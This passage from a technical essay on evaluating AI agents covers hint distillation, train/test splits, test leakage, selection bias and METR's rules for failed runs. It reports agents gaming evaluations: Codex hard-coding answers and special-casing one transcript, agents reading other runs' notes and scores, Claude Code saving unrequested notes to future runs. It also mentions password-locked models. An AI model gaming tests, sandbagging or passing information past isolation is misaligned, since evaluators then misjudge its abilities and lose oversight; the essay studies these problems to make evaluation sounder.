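| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| 50 minutes, first | 10 minutes, afterwards | 46.9 | 59.2 |
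| None | 30 minutes | 31.7 | 39.6 |
| None | 10 minutes | 29.8 | 33.5 |

After fifty minutes of human guidance, the system scored 46.9 with ten minutes of automation. Ten minutes of automation without guidance scored 29.8, so the system evidently kept something useful after the person stopped. A full hour of automation, which scored 36.8, is the fairer comparison because the guided system also had an hour in total.

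Each configuration had only three runs, and their scores varied widely. If the top score is the best of the three, the other two runs averaged 40.8 with 50 minutes of guidance and 36.0 with 30 minutes, compared with 35.8 for an hour of automation. Much of the advantage therefore comes from one good run in each of the mixed arms. The ten participants were young data scientists, and only one had expertise in LLMs, so a more experienced group might have scored differently when guiding the system for the whole hour.

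The tasks do not appear to have been held out. The dataset contained ten survey papers, ten Wikipedia articles and ten patents. The system learns by building tools that bring its output closer to example documents, and the researchers call their results "learning scores" and mention no separate documents for a final test. The experiment gives some reason to think that early guidance helps the system reproduce documents it is already working toward, but it cannot show whether the finished tools would work on a new subject, or whether the benefit came from the tools or from the comments in the prompts. Running the system with the same tools but without the comments would help to separate these two effects.

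Some of the most useful guidance was plain facts rather than methods, such as which databases the agent could reach and where to find the login details. After one participant supplied the missing information, the coding agent produced valid requests in a single iteration. Such facts help with every later task in the same environment. Mistaken feedback also persisted. Early errors could lead to more errors, and Daull and colleagues concluded that the system needs a way to purge them from its memory.

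### Training hints into the weights

Alakuijala and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle every type of task in a collection without carrying all the hints in its prompt. Their answer was to train the hints into the model, in rounds:

1. Run the model on the training tasks with the hints for each type of task, and record what it does.
2. Train the model to act the same way when the hints are missing.
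3. Run the trained agent on the training tasks without hints, look for recurring mistakes, and write a description of each.
4. Have an LLM reviewer search the runs for steps that match a description. Insert a corrective hint at each of those steps and sample better actions.
5. Train on these actions, and repeat from step 3.

The method follows the logic of DAgger, since the later rounds correct the learner in situations it got into itself. The expert is a copy of the model that is given hints, so the person writes a hint once instead of labeling every step.

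Steps 2 and 5 use context distillation. The teacher is the model with the hints in its prompt, and the student is the same model without them. Let s be everything the agent has read so far in a task, and h the hints. The teacher gives each possible next action a a probability p₀(a | s, h), and the student gives it p_θ(a | s), where θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. In a lightly adapted version of the notation in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the loss for one situation is

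L(θ) = KL( p₀(· | s, h) ‖ p_θ(· | s) ) = Σ p₀(a | s, h) · log [ p₀(a | s, h) / p_θ(a | s) ],

where the sum runs over all possible actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. In practice the model writes an action piece by piece, and training compares the probabilities for each piece, or token.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent can either print a value to check it or submit its answer immediately. With a hint about checking, the teacher prints with probability 0.9. Without the hint, the student prints with probability 0.2, and the loss is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training raises the student's probability to 0.85, the loss falls to about 0.01, and the student checks values almost as often without the hint as the teacher does with it.

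Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than copying a single recorded action, because the student also learns what probabilities the teacher assigns to the alternatives. When Alakuijala and colleagues trained on the teacher's chosen tokens instead, using only successful runs, the results were slightly worse. But the loss does not measure whether an action is correct, so if a hint is wrong, the student learns to act on it anyway.

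The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, while keeping the model's original weights fixed. A developer can restore the original model by removing the adapter, but cannot remove a single hint from the adapter.

The student also saw some of the hints during training. Each section of the hints was dropped with probability 0.9, so with five sections, for instance, the student would see no hints in about 59% of cases. This likely keeps the model used to reading hints, which matters when the next round inserts new ones. Otherwise, a distilled model can solve a problem without the hint but fail once the hint is back in the prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) measures how often this happens.

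### Results without the hints

The figures below are success rates on test tasks, averaged over three trials, except for GPT-4o, which was run only once because of the cost. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024.

| Agent | Guidance in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Descriptions of all tools | 61.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hints for all types of task | 88.4% | 81.3% |
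| DeepSeek-V3 | Hints for all types of task | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | Hints for all types of task | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained Llama, round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained Llama, round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Trained Llama, round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

After three rounds, the trained agent did slightly better without hints than the original model did with the right hints for each task. It needed 7–10% as much input text as the other agents and ran three to four times faster than the untrained Llama. Tests of general coding and mathematics showed no sign that the training had damaged other abilities.

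The ToolQA result is more convincing than the OfficeBench result. On OfficeBench, the lead over GPT-4o was 0.4 percentage points on fewer than 100 tasks, with a single trial for GPT-4o, so the two are effectively tied. The gain from round 1 on OfficeBench was also smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Moving the same guidance from a crowded prompt into the weights clearly helped on ToolQA, while most of the improvement on OfficeBench came from the corrections in later rounds.

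Those corrections took little human writing. Over two rounds, the researchers wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, addressing mistakes such as leaving duplicates in a list or misreading what a column meant. These counts exclude the longer explanations and examples behind round 1. The researchers had also designed the method, though they expect an ordinary machine learning engineer could do the same.

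In the main ToolQA test, every question template also appeared in the training tasks, so an agent could do well by learning how to answer each template. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with some templates reserved for the test. The trained agent scored 86.4% on these, down from 97.9% in the main test. The untrained model with only tool descriptions scored 58.3%, down from 61.0%, so the reserved templates were not much harder to begin with. Guidance added 36.9 percentage points on familiar templates and 28.1 on reserved ones, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. Only about 60% carried over when the guidance was given as hints in the prompt. The weights therefore do not seem to have stored answers more than the prompt did, at least in this experiment.

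On new templates, the agent scored about 97% on questions about academic papers, Airbnb listings and coffee prices, but only 73.3% on flights and 75.0% on personal agendas.

### What distillation can miss

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found that context distillation's success depends on who writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it while seeing the hint, as in the first round of *Memento No More*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it without the hint, and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it would have assigned at each point.

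In one experiment, models trained on mathematics problems sorted by how often the model had solved them beforehand. On-policy training worked better than off-policy training on problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy training barely helped, while off-policy training helped a lot. The same gap appeared on 100 held-out problems of this kind.

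An experiment with made-up facts suggests why. The models had to learn sentences such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. They learned all lengths quickly with off-policy training, but with on-policy training they learned the short answers first and the longest ones last. In on-policy training, the teacher can only react to what the student has written, so it can't teach the end of an answer if the student never gets the beginning right. A supervisor's hint about something the agent never does by itself, such as Nguyen's point about direction-dependent damping, would be hard to teach with on-policy training.

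A student trained on text written by the teacher never practises recovering from its own mistakes, a drawback Ross and colleagues identified in imitation learning. Hao and colleagues compromise by keeping the student's attempt up to the point where it goes wrong and having the teacher rewrite only the faulty part. The later rounds of *Memento No More* do something similar with their inserted hints. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Hao and colleagues' method beat the strongest alternative by 5.60% on WebShop and 7.46% on ALFWorld. The guidance came from the model's own analysis of its runs, so these tests do not show how well the method would work with hints from a person.

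The content of the hint also matters. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives the example of a shop assistant agent that made up a customer's name instead of asking for it. The database returned only an error that the user could not be found, which shows where the mistake surfaced but not where the agent made it. Training with a short diagnosis of the mistake recovered most of the benefit of giving the teacher everything, while training with only the environment's reply or the final outcome recovered less than half. This result comes from one training run per condition on a small model, but it agrees with the experience of Wang and Wang, whose evaluator kept reporting symptoms but could not identify the cause.

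A developer who has trained guidance into the weights still has to decide when to delete the written version. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, propose a test for each skill. They set aside some situations with known good actions, then compare the newly trained model without its notes to the original model with them. Let A_W be the share of good actions from the trained model and A_M the share from the original model with notes. The system removes the notes from retrieval only if

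A_W − A_M ≥ δ and A_W > α.

The margin δ sets how much better the trained model must be, and can be slightly negative if a small loss is acceptable. The floor α prevents the system from deleting notes just because the original model also did badly. The skill must also have contributed usable training examples, since otherwise the trained model had nothing to learn it from.

Some skills failed the test, so their notes stayed. On held-out tasks, this selective deletion performed nearly as well as keeping all the notes, and better than deleting them all straight after training. Most of the test situations check only one action at a time, but several actions may be acceptable at a given step, and one early error can change everything that follows. Yang and colleagues therefore also test the agent on complete tasks.

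## Keeping the guided tasks and the test tasks apart

For an unassisted test to show whether guidance generalises, the agent must stay the same throughout, and neither it nor its supervisor can have learned anything about the test tasks beforehand.

### What to freeze

Before the first test task, the developer fixes the model version, prompts, memory, tools, budget and scoring. The model's name alone is not enough to identify the version. NAAIMES warns that different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one compresses the weights or accepts shorter inputs. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, also changes the score. Some variation remains even with all the settings fixed and random sampling turned off.

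In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. They froze each finished program by computing a hash of its files, a short code that changes if any character changes, and checked the hash before every later run. They also recorded the graphics card, driver and planning software, because small numerical differences can change what happens on an identical table layout. Each attempt was limited to 90 commands and 90 simulated seconds. A developer who raises such a limit after seeing an agent run out of time on test tasks has tuned the agent on the test set, just as if they had rewritten its prompt.

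To freeze the memory, the developer can block new entries during the test or restore the same copy before every task. Otherwise, the agent's notes from the first test task become guidance for the second, and the score depends on the order of the tasks. Measuring an agent that learns as it goes is also reasonable, but that score needs a separate label because the agent changes during the test.

Scoring rules can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. Much of the evidence comes from WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) manually reviewed all 165 tasks in a smaller edition. Exact string matching, output formatting and partial checks of the website's state could each change the score even when the agent achieved the same result. Loosening an overly strict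 rule may be right, but a developer who does so after seeing which answers narrowly failed is likely to fix only the errors that hurt their own agent.

A developer should also settle the list of tasks, including any exclusions, before seeing any results. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) reported results on 804 WebArena tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 of the 812 tasks in a later edition, because the other 23 relied on a Wikipedia file that the researchers could not download. If an agent had solved 406 of the 812 tasks, dropping 23 failures would raise its score slightly, from 50% to 51.5%. The order of the tasks can also affect the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena's forum limits how often an agent may post, so posting tasks fail more often when they run one after another.

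### How test tasks leak

Many benchmarks generate their tasks from templates. For example, "show my most recent {status} order" yields one task for cancelled orders and another for pending ones. Sodhi and colleagues count 170 templates in WebArena, with three to five tasks each. If a developer randomly assigns 70% of such tasks to the guided phase and keeps 30% for the test, a test task from a three-task template has a 91% chance of sharing that template with at least one guided task. For a five-task template, the chance is over 99%. The test therefore consists almost entirely of new variants of tasks from the guided phase.

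The remedy is to assign all tasks from a given template to either the guided set or the test set, as Alakuijala and colleagues did when they reserved some ToolQA templates for the test. Newer benchmarks still use templates. Like WebArena, *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious web tasks, builds several tasks from each of its 117 templates.

Near-duplicates can slip through even without a template. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited. They compared it with an earlier program their team had built and tuned on 22 cases. A search for similar transcripts showed that 20 of those cases were recordings in the new data, which gave the old program an unfair advantage. The researchers split their data by recording, so recitations by the same person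 could end up on both sides of the split. That suits an app with regular users, but it is a weaker test of how the program would handle new users.

Agents can also carry information between runs by themselves. In the same project, Claude Code twice saved notes addressed to "future runs" in its long-term memory without being asked. The notes did no harm only because every run used a new folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Bai and colleagues checked the transcripts of 58 early development runs and found five in which the agent had read and copied code, notes or scores from other runs on the same machine.

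Both teams restricted what the agents could access instead of relying on instructions. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave each run a fresh copy of the project with no history and no test data on the disk. Bai and colleagues gave each run its own user account, which could not open the hidden tasks or anyone else's files. They then searched the transcripts for leaks and threw out any run in which the agent had read another run's content.

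People are harder to isolate from the test tasks. NAAIMES asks evaluators not to look at the evaluation set during tuning, but also to read transcripts of failed runs, since a percentage can hide a formatting error or a misread instruction. An evaluator can do both by waiting for the final score before reading the test transcripts, but will then know where the agent failed. Any hints they write for the next version will reflect what they read, even if they copy nothing and try to forget it. The next version therefore needs new test tasks or a supervisor who has not seen the old ones.

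An outside body can also hold the test tasks. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a testing program for models that developers volunteer. The agency runs the models on hidden data in a closed environment. This keeps developers from reading the test tasks, though they can still learn something from any scores they receive.

### Dividing the tasks

The three-way split in the NAAIMES guide of July 2026 allots 70–80% of the items to tuning and 20–30% to the final evaluation. If a benchmark isn't already split, the evaluator splits it and records the reasons for the division. NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

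The rule draws on the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, which asks researchers to prevent leakage and to deal properly with differences between the tuning and test data. To explain why tuning gets so much attention, the institute cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. With such large gains available, developers will keep adjusting their agents for as long as they can, so they need enough tuning tasks.

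Absolute numbers matter more than these percentages, so someone with a very large collection need not use 70% of it for tuning. The number of test tasks also matters more than their share of the collection. The company in the invented sales example had 200 tasks and split them evenly. Under the rule, it might use 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the test. That would give it more tasks for guiding the agent but a less precise estimate of how well the guidance worked. If the agent scored about 58% on the 45 test tasks, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points either way, compared with 10 points on 100 tasks.

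### How different the test tasks should be

A random split shows whether an agent can handle more tasks of the same kind, but developers often want to claim more. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the test tasks should differ from the development tasks. They distinguished four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them. The third column below applies their levels to the sales agent.

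| Level of generality | What to hold out | For the sales agent | Benchmarks with a suitable test set, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | More examples of the same kind | New questions about the same records | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Examples under changed conditions | The same kinds of question after the company renames its columns | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | New kinds of task | Sales forecasts, if the guided phase covered only past sales | 1 of 8 |
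| General-purpose | New domains | Booking travel or editing a video | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, although Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to developers who had merely said they would add a suitable test set. Seven had no test set and no announced plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark was meant for, so another team might have classified some benchmarks differently.

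Their main case was STeP, an agent by Sodhi and colleagues that led the WebArena leaderboard at the time with 35.8%. STeP gives an LLM a library of 14 "policies". Each is a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as searching a list or filling in a form. Policies can call one another. For instance, to find all of a user's code changes, the agent can search the list of projects and start a second search inside each one. Sodhi and colleagues designed the policies by grouping WebArena's own templates by what they required. The 14 policies cover at least 50 of the 170 templates, and the reported score is from the same benchmark.

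Kapoor and colleagues objected that some of this guidance works only on WebArena. STeP reaches a person's profile on the forum by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This stops working if the site changes its address format, and a long task may depend on dozens of such steps. If each of 30 steps had a 1% chance of breaking, 26% of tasks would fail.

It is hard to say how much of STeP's score came from fitting the benchmark. Sodhi and colleagues reported 33%, compared with 15% for the best earlier agent. An agent given instructions and examples from the same policies in one long prompt reached 23%, so organizing the guidance well added about ten points. On the forum, success rose from 11% to 59%, and the researchers noted that the largest gains came on sites where the policies covered more of the templates. That pattern would be expected if much of the improvement came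 from guidance written for particular tasks. However, some of the guidance clearly carries over to other tasks, because STeP also reached 96% on MiniWoB++, a simpler collection of 45 web tasks, with demonstrations from only six of them.

Kapoor and colleagues predicted that STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, but did not test this. They also accepted that its design makes sense for someone who knows the tasks in advance. A company that needs 50 routine jobs done on its own website, for example, may want this kind of agent. But STeP's score is misleading for a buyer who reads it as a success rate for the web in general.

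Later web benchmarks have fixed some of this. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified as keeping the original benchmark's setting but with audited tasks, corrected reference answers and deterministic scoring. Its scores are more trustworthy, but a developer can still write policies for its known tasks. Researchers were still reporting results on WebArena-Verified in October 2026, when *Web$hell* came out.

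In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) dealt with changing websites more directly. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. They wrote 231 goals by hand, without templates, and divided them into training and test goals. Every goal can be attempted on every version, so a drop in score between versions must come from the site's design.

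They then trained Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, on some versions of the sites and tested it on others. After training on the first version alone, it solved 23.0% of tasks on that version, but its score on the fifth fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. After training on the first five versions, it solved 29.7% of tasks on the sixth, which it had not seen, up from 23.0% before training. People had given guidance on only one version of each site, where they refined a plan for each training goal. These plans did not depend on the layout, and a stronger model followed them on the other versions to produce the training examples.

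TimeWarp therefore provides the changed conditions that Kapoor and colleagues wanted for task-specific agents. It does not show how agents cope with an unfamiliar kind of website. Its experiments used small models, so frontier agents may be less brittle. A developer with access to all six versions could also tune an agent to them, which is why Kapoor and colleagues wanted such test sets kept secret.

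### Choosing the best version

Even without any leak, a developer who compares many versions of an agent will tend to overrate the winner. Suppose that 20 versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and that each attempts the same 100 tasks. By chance alone, a version's score varies with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the best version can be expected to score about 59%. It is no better than the others, and its score on new tasks will fall back to around 50%.

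| Equally good versions compared | Expected inflation, 100 tasks | Expected inflation, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

The calculation assumes that the versions succeed and fail independently. Versions of the same agent often fail on the same tasks, which makes their scores more alike and the inflation smaller. Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner may well be better than average, though usually by less than its measured lead.

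The developer can compare the 20 versions on the validation set, as long as nobody reports the winner's validation score as the result. The developer then runs only the winner on the test set, which gives a score that isn't inflated by picking the best of 20. If the developer runs all 20 versions on the test set and reports the best score, that score is inflated too, because the test set has been used as a second validation set.

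### Repeated questions to one test set

In practice, developers often check the test set, change something and check again. The damage depends on how much they learn each time. NIST distinguishes between an AI system's accuracy on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Call the second of these p, and let s be the score on n test tasks drawn independently from that population. If the agent was fixed before anyone drew the tasks, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

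P(|s − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Here ε is the size of the error, and d is the probability of a larger error that the developer will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/d) / (2n)). With n = 100 tasks and d = 0.05, ε is 13.6 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer asks k pass/fail questions about the test set, such as "does this version score above 60%?", and changes the agent after each answer. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the process can end with at most 2^k different agents. In principle, someone who knew how the developer would react to each answer could write down all of these agents before drawing the tasks. The inequality applies to each agent on that list. The chance that at least one of them has a score off by ε or more is at most the sum of the individual chances:

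2^k · 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to d and solving again gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)).

Whichever agent the developer ends up with is on the list, so the bound covers it.

| Pass/fail answers (k) | Bound with 100 tasks | Bound with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 18.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 23.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 29.6 points | 9.4 points |

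With ten answers, the developer would need about 288 tasks to get the guarantee that 100 tasks give with no answers. These are worst-case limits, and a developer who is not trying to exploit the test set will usually see smaller errors.

More detailed feedback weakens the guarantee much faster. An exact score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values, so each score adds ln 101 to the formula instead of ln 2. After ten scores, the bound is 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. A single list of which tasks passed is equivalent to 100 pass/fail answers and gives a bound of 60 points. A supervisor who reads the test transcripts learns even more.

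Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, found a way to answer many more questions safely. The analyst can query the held-out data only through their algorithm, which compares the answer to each question on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and counts this against a limited budget. It also adds noise to the comparison. The analyst can therefore ask a great many questions and get answers that generalise, using up the budget mainly on questions where they have overfitted. But agent developers often have only a few hundred tasks, and with so few, enough noise to protect the test set could easily hide the improvement they are looking for.

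### A hidden bar and a late exam

Bai and colleagues limited feedback more simply. The guide in their experiment was an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code wrote a control program for a robot task, such as placing a phone on a stand, and improved it in rounds on about 45 development layouts, where it could see which attempts failed and why. Once the program succeeded on 96% of these, the system tested it on a second set of 36 to 46 hidden layouts. If the program scored below 94% on the hidden layouts, Claude Code learned only that it had not met the acceptance bar. A human supervisor could follow the same rules.

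A developer learns less from this than from ten free questions, because the work stops at the first pass. That pass can come at any of the ten checks or never, so there are only 11 possible histories. In the formula, ln 11 therefore replaces 10 ln 2, and the bound for 100 tasks falls from 23 points to about 17. With only 40 layouts, as here, the bound would still be about 28 points.

When the rounds ended, the researchers froze the program and then drew 100 new layouts at random for a final exam, rather than relying on the hidden set. Nobody could have tuned the program to these layouts, so k was zero. To pass, a program had to succeed on at least 95 layouts with no safety aborts, such as knocking an object off the table, and meet limits on speed. Each program could take the exam only once.

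Claude Code went through this process 20 times across seven tasks. Eleven programs met both targets, and seven of those passed the exam. The other four succeeded on 95 to 97 layouts but had one to four safety aborts. One of these four had succeeded on all 42 development and all 43 hidden layouts, but sets of that size can easily miss a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts.

The exam's 100 layouts are too few to reliably detect rare aborts. A program that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without aborting. The exam measures the overall success rate better, although a program that succeeds on exactly 95 layouts could still have a true success rate as low as 89%.

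A program can score higher on the layouts used to select it than on later tests, as one program for placing a pair of shoes did. It was the better of two first drafts, and three rounds of repairs produced no version that scored higher on the development layouts. It succeeded on 95% of those layouts, 83% of the hidden ones and 78% of the exam. This is the most extreme case, and many of the other programs did about as well on the exam as before.

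Withholding feedback seems to have lowered performance only slightly, at least on one task. In a later experiment, some sessions could revise the previous program and practise with it, but did not receive the system's results on the development layouts. On average, their programs succeeded on 1.5 fewer of the 45 hidden layouts than programs from sessions that did receive those results. With three repetitions on a single task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

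### Telling coding agents about the split

Askarbekuly and colleagues ran their Quran study twice, and only the second version had a test set. In both versions, a coding agent worked alone for up to an hour or 30 experiments, changing a program and keeping each change that lowered its error score. The score adds up mistakes in identifying verses, in dividing the transcript between them, and in rejecting recordings that contain no recitation. A score of zero is perfect, and a program that rejects every recording scores 2. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each had three runs per version.

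In the first study, the agents optimized the program on the same 258 recordings that determined its score, and the failure reports showed the correct verse numbers. Codex's programs scored about ten times better than Claude Code's. They also contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs checked for a single garbled transcript and returned its answer. The instructions did not prohibit this.

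For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a test set and told both agents that it existed and that memorizing the other 151 would not help. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained memorized verse numbers.

| Average error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
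| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, test recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The experiment cannot support the paper's conclusion that "one paragraph of disclosure" caused the change. Four things changed at once, and the researchers say earlier in the paper that removing the answers left Codex with nothing to memorize. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require repeating the study and changing only that.

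Codex still reduced its error on the visible recordings far below its error on the test recordings. That extra tuning was largely wasted, but Codex's programs were still better than Claude Code's at identifying and dividing verses in new recordings. A large gap between validation and test scores shows that the validation score is too optimistic, not that more tuning made the agent worse.

Codex's overall average is worse because of a single mistake. The test set had only two recordings without recitation, so accepting one of them added 0.5 to that run's error. A split with many tasks can still have far too few of the kind that determines the result.

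The researchers chose the best program for their app by comparing test scores, so its error of 0.079 is probably a little optimistic. One of Claude Code's programs scored within 0.001 of it, so the choice between the two was nearly arbitrary. Selection can hardly explain the gap to the old program, which had an error of 0.760 on the same recordings.

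## Running the test without human help

Even during an unassisted run, people create the agent's accounts, restart crashed machines, and approve actions that the law does not let software take alone. Anyone who calls a run unassisted should say which of these acts they allowed, preferably before the run starts, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that an inconvenient one did not count as help.

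The table sorts these acts by whether they contribute to solving the task, using the invented sales agent as the example.

| What the person does | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Creating a database login before the run | Not help, but report the hours |
| Repair of broken infrastructure | Restarting a crashed database server | Not help, if the agent did not cause the fault |
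| A step that law or policy reserves for people | Signing a tax filing | Not a failure, but list it, because users will have to do it too |
| Answering the agent's question | Saying which currency to use | Live help, unless every run gets the same prepared answer |
| Stopping the run | Cutting off an agent that has begun deleting records | Not help, and the run fails |
| Help with the task itself | Pointing out a wrong column | Live help, so the run is no longer unassisted |

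Engineers should finish setup before the run and keep it the same for every task. An engineer who reads a test task and then installs exactly the software it needs has given the agent a hint.

Repairs are harder to judge, because evaluators mostly go looking for broken infrastructure after a run has failed. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, and an evaluator wrongly blames 30% of its failures on the infrastructure and reruns those tasks once. The expected score becomes

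0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.672,

or about 67%, although the agent is no better than before. To avoid this, evaluators can ask whether they would also have thrown out the run if the agent had succeeded. If a server was faulty for an hour, for example, they can discard every run from that hour, whatever the result.

A person who only approves a reserved step adds nothing to the solution. But if they refuse and the agent tries again, the refusal is a veto, like Nguyen's rejection of the multiplier, and counts as live help.

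Evaluators can reasonably disagree about how to treat an agent's questions. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines list trying to ask a human for clarification and waiting for confirmation among an agent's easily fixed failures, because nobody is there to reply in its tests. In ordinary work, though, an agent that doesn't know whether "last year" means the calendar year or the financial year ought to ask. Even a short answer improvised during the run is live help, so an evaluator can instead remove the ambiguity from the task or write one answer in advance and give it to every agent that asks.

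A supervisor can stop a run without helping the agent, as long as they don't use the agent's answer to decide when to stop it. If the agent keeps rewriting its answer and the supervisor stops it when the answer looks right, the supervisor has chosen the answer.

An agent can also find human help for itself. The autonomous systems that concern METR in its 2024 protocol include ones that hire or manipulate people to do part of the work. This is a sensible exception to the rule against human help, because an agent that hires a freelancer has to find, brief and pay them, so the result still reflects its own abilities. If its developer simply gives it an answer, the agent has done none of that work.

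### METR's rules for failed runs

METR's elicitation guidelines also let evaluators correct some of the agent's mistakes during the test. The goal is a score that shows what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without evaluators having to do all that work themselves. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions |
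| Real | No obvious fix, and the model may be unable to learn the skill | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for these tasks, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget |

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, put it in the best available scaffold, and choose the version that performs best.
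2. Run it on the validation set and find the main causes of failure. Fix or patch every spurious failure, and try to remove real failures and tradeoffs by training the model or improving the scaffold.
3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has had attention. Evaluators may also stop once they have dealt with the five biggest causes, if new ones keep appearing.
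4. Run the agent on the test set and identify every failure.
5. If a failure is spurious, fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success.
6. Leave the remaining failures as failures.

Patching a failure means correcting that one mistake without fixing its cause. For instance, if an agent has stopped to wait for permission, someone could tell it to go ahead.

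As an exception to step 6, evaluators may decide during validation to patch a particular tradeoff wherever it occurs, including in the test. The guidelines are less clear about real failures. Their summary says not to correct these at test time, but the detailed steps offer the same option as for tradeoffs. An evaluator who used that option freely could patch almost anything they had already seen on the validation set.

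It can be hard to tell the three kinds apart. Bugs in the agent's code, the task or the infrastructure are always spurious. A failure is also spurious if the agent lacked a fact that would be useful on every task, such as today's date, but it is real if the agent lacked a hint about one particular task. During the sales agent's test, an evaluator could therefore tell it what year it is, but not that the March figures are in the second table. A bad habit is spurious only if the agent keeps making the same mistake in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. If a browsing tool garbles one unusual website, METR classes the problem as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because developers could otherwise keep adding special code for each site in the test.

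An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts and confirm that every failed run has a summary of what went wrong, and that the evaluators had an acceptable reason to leave it as a failure. For example, the problem may never have appeared on the validation set, or the evaluators may have tried and failed to fix it there. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the lock should not lower the final score.

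These checks mainly guard against scores that are too low. If the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or redo runs, METR treats the drop as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. It is much more cautious when a success looks undeserved. Evaluators should alter the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug or a fresh human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. A company advertising its agent is tempted to make the score too high, so someone reviewing its claims would need to read the successful runs as well, and look for patches.

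METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or that they respond to fixes as expected.

There does not seem to be a revised version. METR's *Updates* page lists none up to November 2026. Its newer advice, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers other questions, such as whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

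METR's current practice looks stricter than its guidelines, judging by its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026. Staff first deal with spurious failures on a small validation set. They then start six independent runs of each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, repair faulty tasks, and have several people review runs that may involve cheating. METR doesn't mention staff patching an agent's mistakes during the test or counting its failures as successes.

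### How much a few disputed runs matter

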